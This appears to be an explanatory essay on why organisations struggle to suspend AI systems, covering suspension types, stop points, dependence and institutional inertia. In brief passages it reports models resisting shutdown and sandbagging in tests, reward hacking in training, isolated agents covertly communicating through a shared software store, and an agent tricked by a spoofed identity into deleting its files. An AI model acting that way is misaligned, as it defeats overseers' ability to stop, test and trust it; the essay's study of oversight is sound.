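# Why Useful AI Systems Are Hard to Switch Off, and How to Design the Authority to Suspend Them

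## What does it mean to suspend an AI system?

Suspending an AI system means taking it out of use for a time, with the possibility of bringing it back. Organisations face this decision because they now give AI systems important work, and a system that once did that work well may later give its users reason to doubt it. Some systems only produce text for a person to read. Others, known as agents, can act directly through tools such as file systems, web browsers and payment accounts. An agent that goes wrong can delete files or send money before anyone looks. Stopping such a system requires somebody with the authority to do so as well as a technical means, though public debate often treats it as an engineering problem and speaks of a "kill switch".

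People can have the ability to stop something without the authority to do so, and vice versa. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of process plants in the United States, where federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees, even if they see the danger first, have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California went further by requiring refinery employers to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. AI regulators tend to have the opposite problem, because the legal power to order a stop doesn't give them control over a company's servers.

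Even having both doesn't guarantee that someone will act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

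Many organisations that use AI are not sure they have even the technical means to stop it. ISACA (2026), a professional body for people who work in IT audit, governance and security, polled more than 3,400 of them. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it could do so within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Respondents who did not know may have colleagues who do, so the figures measure awareness better than capacity. Unclear authority to halt a system is a separate problem. Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argued in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* in April 2026 that someone in each US agency should be able to halt or narrow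 a system without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews.

### Narrowing, suspension, rollback and withdrawal

Sidney's "halt or narrow" already names two different actions, and there are two more worth keeping apart.

*Narrowing* keeps a system in use with fewer users, tasks, tools or permissions. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept developing its Astra model but moved it into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

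*Suspension* takes an AI system out of use for a time, with the possibility of return. The AI company Anthropic cut off all access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, and returned Fable 5 to service worldwide on 1 July.

*Rollback* replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview, a model in training, after finding reward hacking, in which a model gets its training score without doing the task as intended.

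*Withdrawal* means making a system unavailable with no plan to restore it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) reports that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and that Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

These categories are less distinct in practice. The US government's June 2026 order was a narrowing by these definitions, because it required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the two models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it blocked everyone, and the narrowing became a suspension. An organisation can take the milder action only if someone has already built the control for it. Rollback may not remove a fault, because the earlier version may share it. For cases where nobody can tell, O'Brien and colleagues include the option of withdrawing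 previous versions too.

Suspension and withdrawal look the same on the first day. They differ in what is planned next, above all in the restart conditions, which set out what must be shown, and to whom, before the system returns to use. *Manage*, part of the AI risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers removal from operation "either temporarily or permanently" and advises organisations to set criteria for redeployment. Without such criteria, a suspension can become a withdrawal by default. Other documents use different terms. In the EU's AI Act, "recall" covers returning a system to its provider as well as disabling its use. O'Brien and colleagues use "narrowing" to mean making a less general version of a model for one application.

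### An invented insurer

The example from here on is a hypothetical insurer that uses an AI agent to handle home insurance claims. The agent reads each claim and its supporting documents, decides whether the policy covers the loss, works out the amount and pays the customer. The insurer's claims handlers used to do all of this. The head of claims owns the agent, meaning she answers for it inside the company. An outside firm, the developer, built the model the agent runs on and supplies it over the internet. The insurer is the operator (the EU AI Act's word is "deployer") because it uses the system in its own work.

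### Where to stop a system

Suppose the head of claims wants to stop the agent this afternoon. The agent's model only produces output. To pay a customer, it outputs a payment request, and no money moves until a program carries the request out. That program is ordinary software, and it holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the payment system. Perez rightly emphasizes the distinction between the model and this program. Revoking a key or cutting a connection will stop the program from acting, whatever the model produces.

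He lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors and the power supply. It is more convenient for an operator to group the hardware together and add a place he leaves out, the operator's own workflow.

| Where | What a stop there does | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
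|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Developer |
| The program that runs the model | Ends the agent's activity on that server | A copy of the program, if someone starts it elsewhere; the model, for its other customers | Operator or cloud company |
| Credentials and tools | Closes the agent's access to an account or service | Other routes to the same goal, if the program retries or finds a substitute | Operator |
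| The cloud service and its hardware | Ends all computing on those machines | Effects outside the machines; the logs may be lost | Developer, cloud company or data centre |
| The operator's workflow | Sends new work to people or simpler software | Cases the agent already holds | Operator |

No row of the table describes a complete stop. If the developer switches off the model, payments that the agent has already requested may still go out. If the insurer revokes one key, the program may try another channel. Agents working in groups can create more channels. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components. Anyone trying to stop them would then have had to intervene in that store as well.

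The operator has the most control over the workflow. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, describes a switch that lets users turn off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running. CSIRO combines it with a human expert who can approve or override decisions, a guard that lets the AI component run only under predefined conditions, and a way to return the system to its state before a bad decision. A Baidu self-driving minibus, for example, switches to manual driving when the staff member on board brakes. CSIRO acknowledges that with the AI off, the system works only as well as its non-AI parts. For the insurer, those parts are people it may no longer employ.

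Buyers should also check which kind of control a product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty deployed agents, treats a user's ability to revoke approval for an agent's actions as a separate feature from a stop or abort control. An agent might have only the first, in which case the head of claims could refuse the next payment but would have no direct way to end a run already under way.

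A stop also does not undo payments already made, letters already sent or records already changed, wherever the halt occurs. The aim is therefore a safe state, in which the halted system and its unfinished tasks cause no further harm. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process held in check. At the insurer, the danger would come from unfinished tasks, such as a claim approved but unpaid, or a payment instruction held by two systems that may both carry it out.

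Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the means of stopping them must lie outside the model.

### Perez's four questions

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine. The first is about what he calls technical affordances, meaning what people can interrupt, at which site, how quickly, and with what harm to bystanders. Knowing where the controls are answers this question. The second is about interruption authority, or who may stop the system, under what conditions and against whose objection. The third is about epistemic triggers, the evidence that justifies a stop. The fourth is about epistemic standing, or whose knowledge counts when someone starts, confirms or contests a stop.

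Triggers and standing are easy to confuse. A trigger is what someone has to know, and standing is about who has to know it. If the insurer's rule is "suspend when wrongful refusals rise", that is a trigger, but it leaves open whether a customer's complaint or an experienced claims handler's hunch is enough to start the process, or only a statistic from the data team. Railways give standing to both passengers and staff. A passenger can raise the alarm based on what he sees, while drivers and controllers check it and manage the trains around him.

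The four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the steps, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. They are harder to answer for an AI agent. The developer, operator and cloud company can each stop part of it. The company with the most to lose from a stop often judges the evidence, and knowledge of the fault is spread among people who may never speak to each other. The framework helps clarify the dispute of June 2026. Anthropic could already cut off access to its models, so a better switch would not have resolved the dispute. Anthropic and the government disagreed about who should have the power to order a cutoff, what evidence should be required, and who should make the final decision on whether the models were safe.

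The system also needs a way to verify who is giving a stop command, because a command that anyone can forge is a security hole. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

The framework lists things to settle without settling them. For example, it doesn't specify how strong the head of claims's evidence has to be. It does make gaps visible, and these seem to be common, since nobody stopped the system in roughly four fifths of the AI incidents that Perez analysed.

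### What degraded trust means

The evidence will usually fall well short of a disaster. Trust in a system has degraded when the grounds for relying on it have weakened, even if no one has yet shown serious harm. NIST does not require harm before action either. Its reasons for bypassing or deactivating a system include risks that exceed the organisation's tolerance and an impending risk that nobody can fix in time.

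The most familiar form is drift, a change in a system's performance after it goes into use. The insurer's agent might price repairs correctly in its first year and then price them too low as building costs rise. Perez describes another kind of drift, in which an agent takes a series of reasonable-looking steps that ends in a violation. No single step would justify stopping the agent. Still, in one 2026 experiment that he cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they occurred.

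Behaviour can also be unexplained without being wrong. If the agent begins to pay one group of claims much faster than the rest and nobody can say why, the head of claims has less reason to rely on the next payment, even if each one so far has been correct. Exceeded permissions are easier to identify. An agent that opens customers' medical files to settle a claim for a burst pipe has gone outside its task. The insurer may share the blame if it gave the agent access to everything, because no control will then register a breach.

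A failed evaluation is also grounds for suspension, and so is an inconclusive one. OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026 because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

Degraded trust in an AI system is a reason to decide whether to suspend it, but suspension is not automatic. NIST notes that performance outside the intended use does not always increase risk, and an odd pattern of payments may have an ordinary explanation. Sometimes the right decision will be to narrow what the system is allowed to do.

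Lost confidence in the monitoring is the most awkward case because it casts doubt on the evidence about everything else. Logs go missing, or a check turns out to have tested the wrong thing. Models can contribute to the problem by deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities, known as sandbagging, as some have in experiments. Perez is cautious about these results because the scenarios are artificial and nobody knows how often models do this in ordinary use. But the insurer could have a monitoring problem even if its model isn't scheming. If its monitor broke a month ago, it would have seen no alerts since then, whether the agent was working well or badly.

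## How do organisations become dependent on AI systems?

An organisation depends on an AI system when it can't do the work acceptably without the system. In its first month with the claims agent, the insurer still employs everyone who used to decide claims, and they could go back to their old jobs that afternoon if the head of claims turned the agent off. Three years later, turning it off might leave thousands of customers waiting for money to repair their homes. This dependence builds up through smaller decisions, most of them sensible at the time, without anyone at the insurer choosing it.

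### Faster work and fewer people

The agent decides claims in minutes instead of the days a handler needed, and the insurer adjusts the rest of its work to that pace. It promises customers a decision within 48 hours. It stops sorting claims by urgency, because the agent handles them all at once. It sells more policies, because the claims department no longer limits how many customers it can serve. By then, the original handlers could not process the new volume of claims or meet the 48-hour deadline, even if all of them still worked there.

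Some of the claims handlers leave, and the insurer doesn't replace them. It closes the phone line for reporting damage and cancels the licence for the old claims software. Its security team removes the remaining handlers' permission to make payments, because unused credentials are a risk. If the head of claims then suspends the agent, an experienced handler can still decide a simple claim but no longer has permission to pay it.

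The work of the remaining staff changes too. In *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026) describes skilled employees who begin to review a system's recommendations instead of doing their own analysis. New recruits learn to use the tool but not the reasoning it replaced, and senior people retire, taking with them their knowledge of why the rules are as they are. He points out that people also develop the judgment they need for senior jobs by doing junior analytical ones, so a company that automates the junior jobs may run short of experts years later. This is an opinion essay without data, and its main example, the money-laundering scandal at Danske Bank, is about badly documented decisions rather than AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and there are some measurements of it in medicine.

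### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured how well doctors who had become used to such a tool performed without it.

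The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The date of each examination determined whether the tool was on or off, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

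Before the AI tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, their rate in 648 examinations without the tool was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the doctors' unaided rate in the same period but no higher than their rate before the tool was introduced.

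This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, most obviously a heavier workload. After Poland paused its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raised workload as a possible explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

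The later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised the detection rate, so the result is more worrying than it first appears. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is somewhat reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

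A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed entirely. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After removal |
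|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before. The trial could have missed a modest decline, because some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. Ordinary learning may also have hidden a loss of skill over the roughly two years that the inexperienced group took to finish. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. It found no decline in unaided detection, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called it reassuring.

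The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. If so, a suspension would be hardest at the start, when staff still work as though the system were there to catch what they miss.

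Even the Polish result may understate how much skill the insurer's staff will lose. Those doctors still did every examination themselves, with or without help, whereas the claims agent does the handlers' whole job. A handler who has not priced a burst pipe for three years has lost more practice than any doctor in either study, and neither study measured the effect of losing that much.

### Software, suppliers and monitors

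Other software comes to rely on the agent, just as people do. The finance department feeds the agent's estimates into the program that calculates how much money the insurer must hold in reserve. A fraud system reads its summaries, and a booking system sends out builders as soon as the agent approves a repair. Each connection saves somebody work. After a few years, turning off the agent leaves the reserves out of date and stops builders from being sent out. The head of claims may not know about half of these connections until they fail.

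The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* compares this with banks that are "too big to fail". Removing a system that other valuable things depend on damages those things too, which gives the people who value them a reason to oppose the removal. At the insurer, the finance director might reasonably object to a suspension even though she has never used the agent.

The insurer also becomes tied to the developer. Its staff have spent months adjusting the agent's instructions to suit one model and have designed their tests to catch the errors that model tends to make. Records of past decisions are stored in the developer's format. The contract may commit the insurer to a minimum payment whether or not it uses the service. Economists call the expense of moving to another supplier a switching cost. An insurer that distrusts one model could switch to another, but only after redoing much of this work,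 and a rushed replacement may have its own faults.

A second supplier on standby helps with this problem but not with the larger one, which is that the insurer still can't manage without AI. The two suppliers' claims products may also run on the same underlying model, despite their different names. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail together. If a fault in a shared model led every insurer to stop using it on the same day, they would all be looking for temporary claims handlers at once.

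Finally, the insurer buys a second AI system to flag the agent's suspicious decisions, because no team of handlers can read 1,500 decisions a week closely. The second system may well catch more errors than tired people would, but the insurer now needs AI to find out whether its AI is working. If both systems run on the same model, any doubt about that model applies to both, and suspending it would stop both the agent and the means of investigating it.

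### Increasing returns and switching costs

Economists studied this kind of trap long before modern AI. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur examined technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable as more people adopt them. This happens because users learn to get more out of them, suppliers improve them, and compatible products appear.

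In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Some adopters naturally prefer A. Such a person gets a value of *a* from technology A and a smaller value *b* from technology B, plus an extra *r* for each earlier adopter of whichever one she picks. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of earlier adopters, she will choose B against her own preference when

*b* + *r* × *n*B > *a* + *r* × *n*A, which is the same as *n*B − *n*A > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

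Suppose someone is choosing between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 more to her, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, she picks B. So does everyone who shares her taste, as do those who already preferred B, so B's lead keeps growing. Arthur called this lock-in. Which technology wins can depend on who happened to arrive first, and it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

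Paul David had made a similar argument about typewriters in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. He emphasised that the typists' training was hard to reverse because it was tied to one layout, even though manufacturers could change a typewriter's keys fairly cheaply. The insurer's staff are in the typists' position once they have learned to supervise an agent instead of deciding claims.

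Arthur's adopters are separate buyers, but something similar can happen inside one company. Each department that uses the agent makes it more useful to the next, because the data is already there and the staff already know the system. Each one also adds work that stopping the agent would interrupt. The following figures are invented and assume that a handler can decide 20 claims a week and that a suspension lasts two weeks.

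| Stage | Claims a week | Handlers | Undecided claims after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer adopts the agent and keeps its staff | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| It sells more policies | 1,500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| It doesn't replace 30 handlers who leave | 1,500 | 20 | 2,200 |
| Lack of practice slows the rest to 15 claims a week | 1,500 | 20 | 2,400 |

The second and third steps both make money, and a manager who refused them would have trouble explaining why. Their cost appears only if someone has to stop the agent, so it is easy to leave out of the budget, but it makes the agent harder to stop. In the first stage, the head of claims could suspend the agent on a mild suspicion because a false alarm would cause her little trouble. By the last stage, acting on the same suspicion would leave 2,400 households without an answer, so she may reasonably wait for more evidence, even though the agent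 is no safer than before.

Lock-in of this kind is not inevitable. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY was weak, which would mean that typists lost little by staying with it. Switching between AI models may also be easier than switching keyboards, because people can instruct most models in ordinary language. That helps an insurer replace one model with another, but it helps much less when the insurer has to work without any model, because the staff and manual processes it would need are gone.

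### A sudden stop in Italy

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, which provided an early test of what happens when people suddenly lose access to a widely used AI system. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Two economists at Monash University used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to look for an effect on programmers.

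*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Over the next three business days there was no significant difference. Broader measures of activity showed no significant fall even at the start, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

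The 50% figure still circulates, but the economists have replaced the paper it came from with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new paper covers more than 36,000 people, adds Spain to the comparison and measures output more broadly. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban had no significant effect on overall output, though Italian users became less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project, by about a third relative to the average. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. This may be because ChatGPT had been distracting beginners or giving them wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong.

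So a sudden stop did little measurable damage, and it may have helped some people. This is a poor guide to what would happen today, because Italy stopped only one product, before most of the mechanisms described above had time to take effect. ChatGPT was only about four months old, and few employers can have reorganised around it or let staff go because of it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, as did rival chatbots.

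Many Italians also seem to have got around the ban. On the ban's first working day, Google searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index, then subsided over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-block way into an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. The quick recovery in releases may reflect how fast programmers regained access to ChatGPT, rather than how well they worked without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing access.

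Staff workarounds are a problem for anyone planning a suspension. The insurer's handlers could not secretly restart the claims agent, but as the backlog grew they could paste customers' documents into chatbots on their own phones. Several AI systems that the insurer didn't know about would then have replaced one that it distrusted but could monitor.

### Two withdrawals that met resistance

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily, which was a reason to remove it. But users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move important uses, such as generating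 creative ideas, to a newer model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's manner.

These users wanted the old model back even though they had a newer one from the same company in the same app. Some had grown attached to the old model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. *Can't we just unplug it?* had predicted that emotional dependence might create as much resistance to shutdowns as economic dependence does.

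OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, announcing that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. Fortune reported that some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI kept to its plan. Running the old and new models side by side for about six months had given most people time to switch. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how much the remaining users relied on GPT-4o. OpenAI also kept the model in its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. People can open a different model in an app, but software built on the old one may need to be rewritten and tested before it can switch.

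The US government, as a customer, had come to depend on Anthropic's models. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies in a Truth Social post to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. This dispute was separate from the one over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

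The government allowed six more months' use of a product from a company it had just called a security risk. This suggests that officials did not believe the department could stop at once. The government may have chosen the period for bargaining or contractual reasons, however, so it does not show how long replacement takes. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to block a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. An agency halfway through replacing the models then had to plan for the possibility that it would be allowed to keep them.

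### Developers depend on their own models

The companies that build AI systems are among their heaviest users, even though they employ many of the people who understand the systems and so might seem best able to do without them. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

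Anthropic's figure comes from its own count and measures code rather than work. Engineers still decide what to build, may spend much of their time reviewing what Claude produces, and may still know how to write code themselves. But the figure does show how far a company can reorganise in little more than a year. If Anthropic found a serious fault in Claude and suspended its internal use, its engineers would have to look for the cause without the tool that had been writing most of their code. If they kept using Claude for the investigation, they would be relying on the model they had just decided not to trust.

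## Why do harmful systems keep running when someone could stop them?

Dependence makes stopping a system disruptive, but organisations also leave systems running when stopping them would cause little disruption. Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful system. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop his categories, he had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Where their classifications differed, he settled the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

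Nothing stopped the system in 972 of those incidents, about 80%. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the system while it was doing harm, so the 972 include incidents in which nobody stood by and let the harm continue. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez also counts no stop in an incident where a security robot collided with a small child at a Californian shopping mall, although the mall docked its robots within days.

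For each incident he also asked what could have stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, someone had a way to stop it and didn't use it. In another 506, the technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make somebody else use it. In the remaining 126, stopping the system was possible, but someone would first have had to build the technology.

Built-in technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, account for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies and other owners stopped 76 systems themselves, government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34.

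The pattern reverses for physical harm and for systems that act with little supervision. The table sorts the 632 incidents by type of harm and again by the system's autonomy.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| | | |
| System that only produces output | 467 | 71 |
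| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| System that acts on its own | 5 | 30 |

A company can take down a chatbot that defames people, but nobody could have stopped the Tesla in time, because nothing in the car had registered the lorry. The bottom row is still a poor guide to an agent like the insurer's, because 23 of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents.

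### How far to trust these figures

The database contains only reported incidents. A harm that someone quietly prevents rarely makes the news, so the true share of harmful systems that nobody stops is probably below 80%. The two models also gave different answers about what had stopped the system in 20% of incidents, and about whether a stop had been feasible in 40%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, he changed five.

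The finding about missing authority also depends on a rule about deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread online. Perez told both models to classify these harms as gaps in legal authority, because he thought the victims mainly lacked a law that would force platforms to remove the material. He tested the rule's effect by reversing 78 disputed cases it had settled, which lowers the legal share from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But the models had already applied the rule while classifying, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to about 41%. That reading is defensible, since nobody can yet screen such content reliably before it spreads. The rule doesn't affect the finding that few of the stops were built-in cut-offs, so that finding is firmer.

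The count of 340 unused stops is also rough, because the models often classified cases differently when a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Such a case could count as an unused stop or as a missing power to compel the company. Perez counted these cases as unused stops when no other rule settled them. Under either classification, somebody could have acted and didn't, and the figures don't show why.

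### The button nobody pressed

The escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026 is a simple case of people not using authority they had. Two riders briefly pulled at the trapped man before moving on, and others walked past on the adjacent stairs. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. People usually do step in when a stranger is in trouble. In a study Perez cites of security footage from several countries, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. At Davis, those who tried to help pulled at the man instead of stopping the escalator. They may not have noticed the stop button, or may not have thought it was theirs to press.

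Institutions sometimes make it less likely that people will stop a harmful system. Washington's transit authority used to avoid drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The fear was reasonable, because an emergency stop can throw people off their feet. But officials could easily imagine a prank, and they gave less weight to the risk that someone would need a button and not find it. The authority ordered prominent signs only in 1989, after a rider was strangled when clothing caught in an escalator.

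Training and a clear duty do not solve the problem either. Airline pilots are explicitly instructed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach to the runway is unstable, for example because the plane is coming in too fast. They are experts with full authority to do this, but they do it in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. Most of the landings they continue end safely, and each safe landing makes the next unstable approach seem less alarming.

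### How reluctance builds up

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, engineers investigated, explained the damage, and concluded that it was within a tolerable range. The shuttle came back safely, so the range seemed right, and they accepted somewhat worse damage on a later flight. Vaughan argued that these people were mostly following the rules, but had gradually changed their standard of what was normal through a series of reasonable decisions.

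The same could happen at the insurer. Suppose the agent refuses a few valid claims for storm damage in its first winter. Handlers correct the ones that customers complain about, and the monthly report lists them as expected errors. When the number doubles the following winter, the managers compare it with last year's figure, and it looks to them like a modest rise in a familiar problem.

People also find it harder to give up on something they chose. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some made the first investment themselves, while others were told that a predecessor had made it. All of them then learned how it had performed and allocated another $20 million. When the first investment had failed, students who had made it themselves put about $13 million more into the same division,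 compared with about $9 million for those who had inherited it. Staw called this escalation of commitment. We can't infer from a role-play with students how strong the effect is among executives, who have more information and more to lose. Still, a head of claims who picked the agent and defended it to her board is in the position of the students who made the first investment themselves.

She would also cause more visible harm by suspending the agent than by leaving it running. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 4% of the 1,500 claims it handles each week. Those 60 households each receive a separate letter and don't know about the others. If she suspends the agent for two weeks, 2,400 households will be waiting for an answer, and they will all know whom to blame. Wrongful refusals would take forty weeks to affect as many households, although a refusal does a family more damage than a short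 delay. Everyone will see the backlog she caused if her suspicion turns out to be wrong, and even if she is right, nobody will be able to point to the refusals she prevented.

Organisations tend to keep a system running when stopping it is costly, disruptive or nobody's job. This tendency, called institutional inertia, doesn't require anyone to be malicious or even careless.

### Why the person watching may not act

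The usual remedy is to assign a person to watch the system. This works less well than hoped because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right. Attention also fades when someone has to watch a process that almost never requires intervention. Perez cites Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that such policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform.

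Making people feel responsible for a harmful system may do little to get them to stop it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what would lead drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. Drivers who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. Most accepted that they were responsible while it drove, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. The comparison with managers is limited, because the researchers asked about intentions rather than observing emergencies, and a manager may have a week to act rather than a second. Still, a rule that only names a responsible person relies on the same link between accepting responsibility and acting on it.

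Responsibility is also often divided among vendors, developers, managers, data suppliers and regulators, as *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) notes. The paper argues that organisations avoid assigning blame because doing so creates legal risk, but it is conceptual and doesn't measure how common the problem is. At the insurer, a claims handler might notice strange refusals and assume that the data team is looking into them. The data team might see a small shift in the averages and assume that the handlers would have complained about anything serious, so both groups could reasonably wait for the other to act.

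The person who takes the blame when an automated system fails may have had little control over it. Legal scholars call this person a "liability sponge". She has a reason to stop the system if she thinks it is about to fail, but she also has a reason not to put her doubts in writing, because a written warning proves that she knew of the risk.

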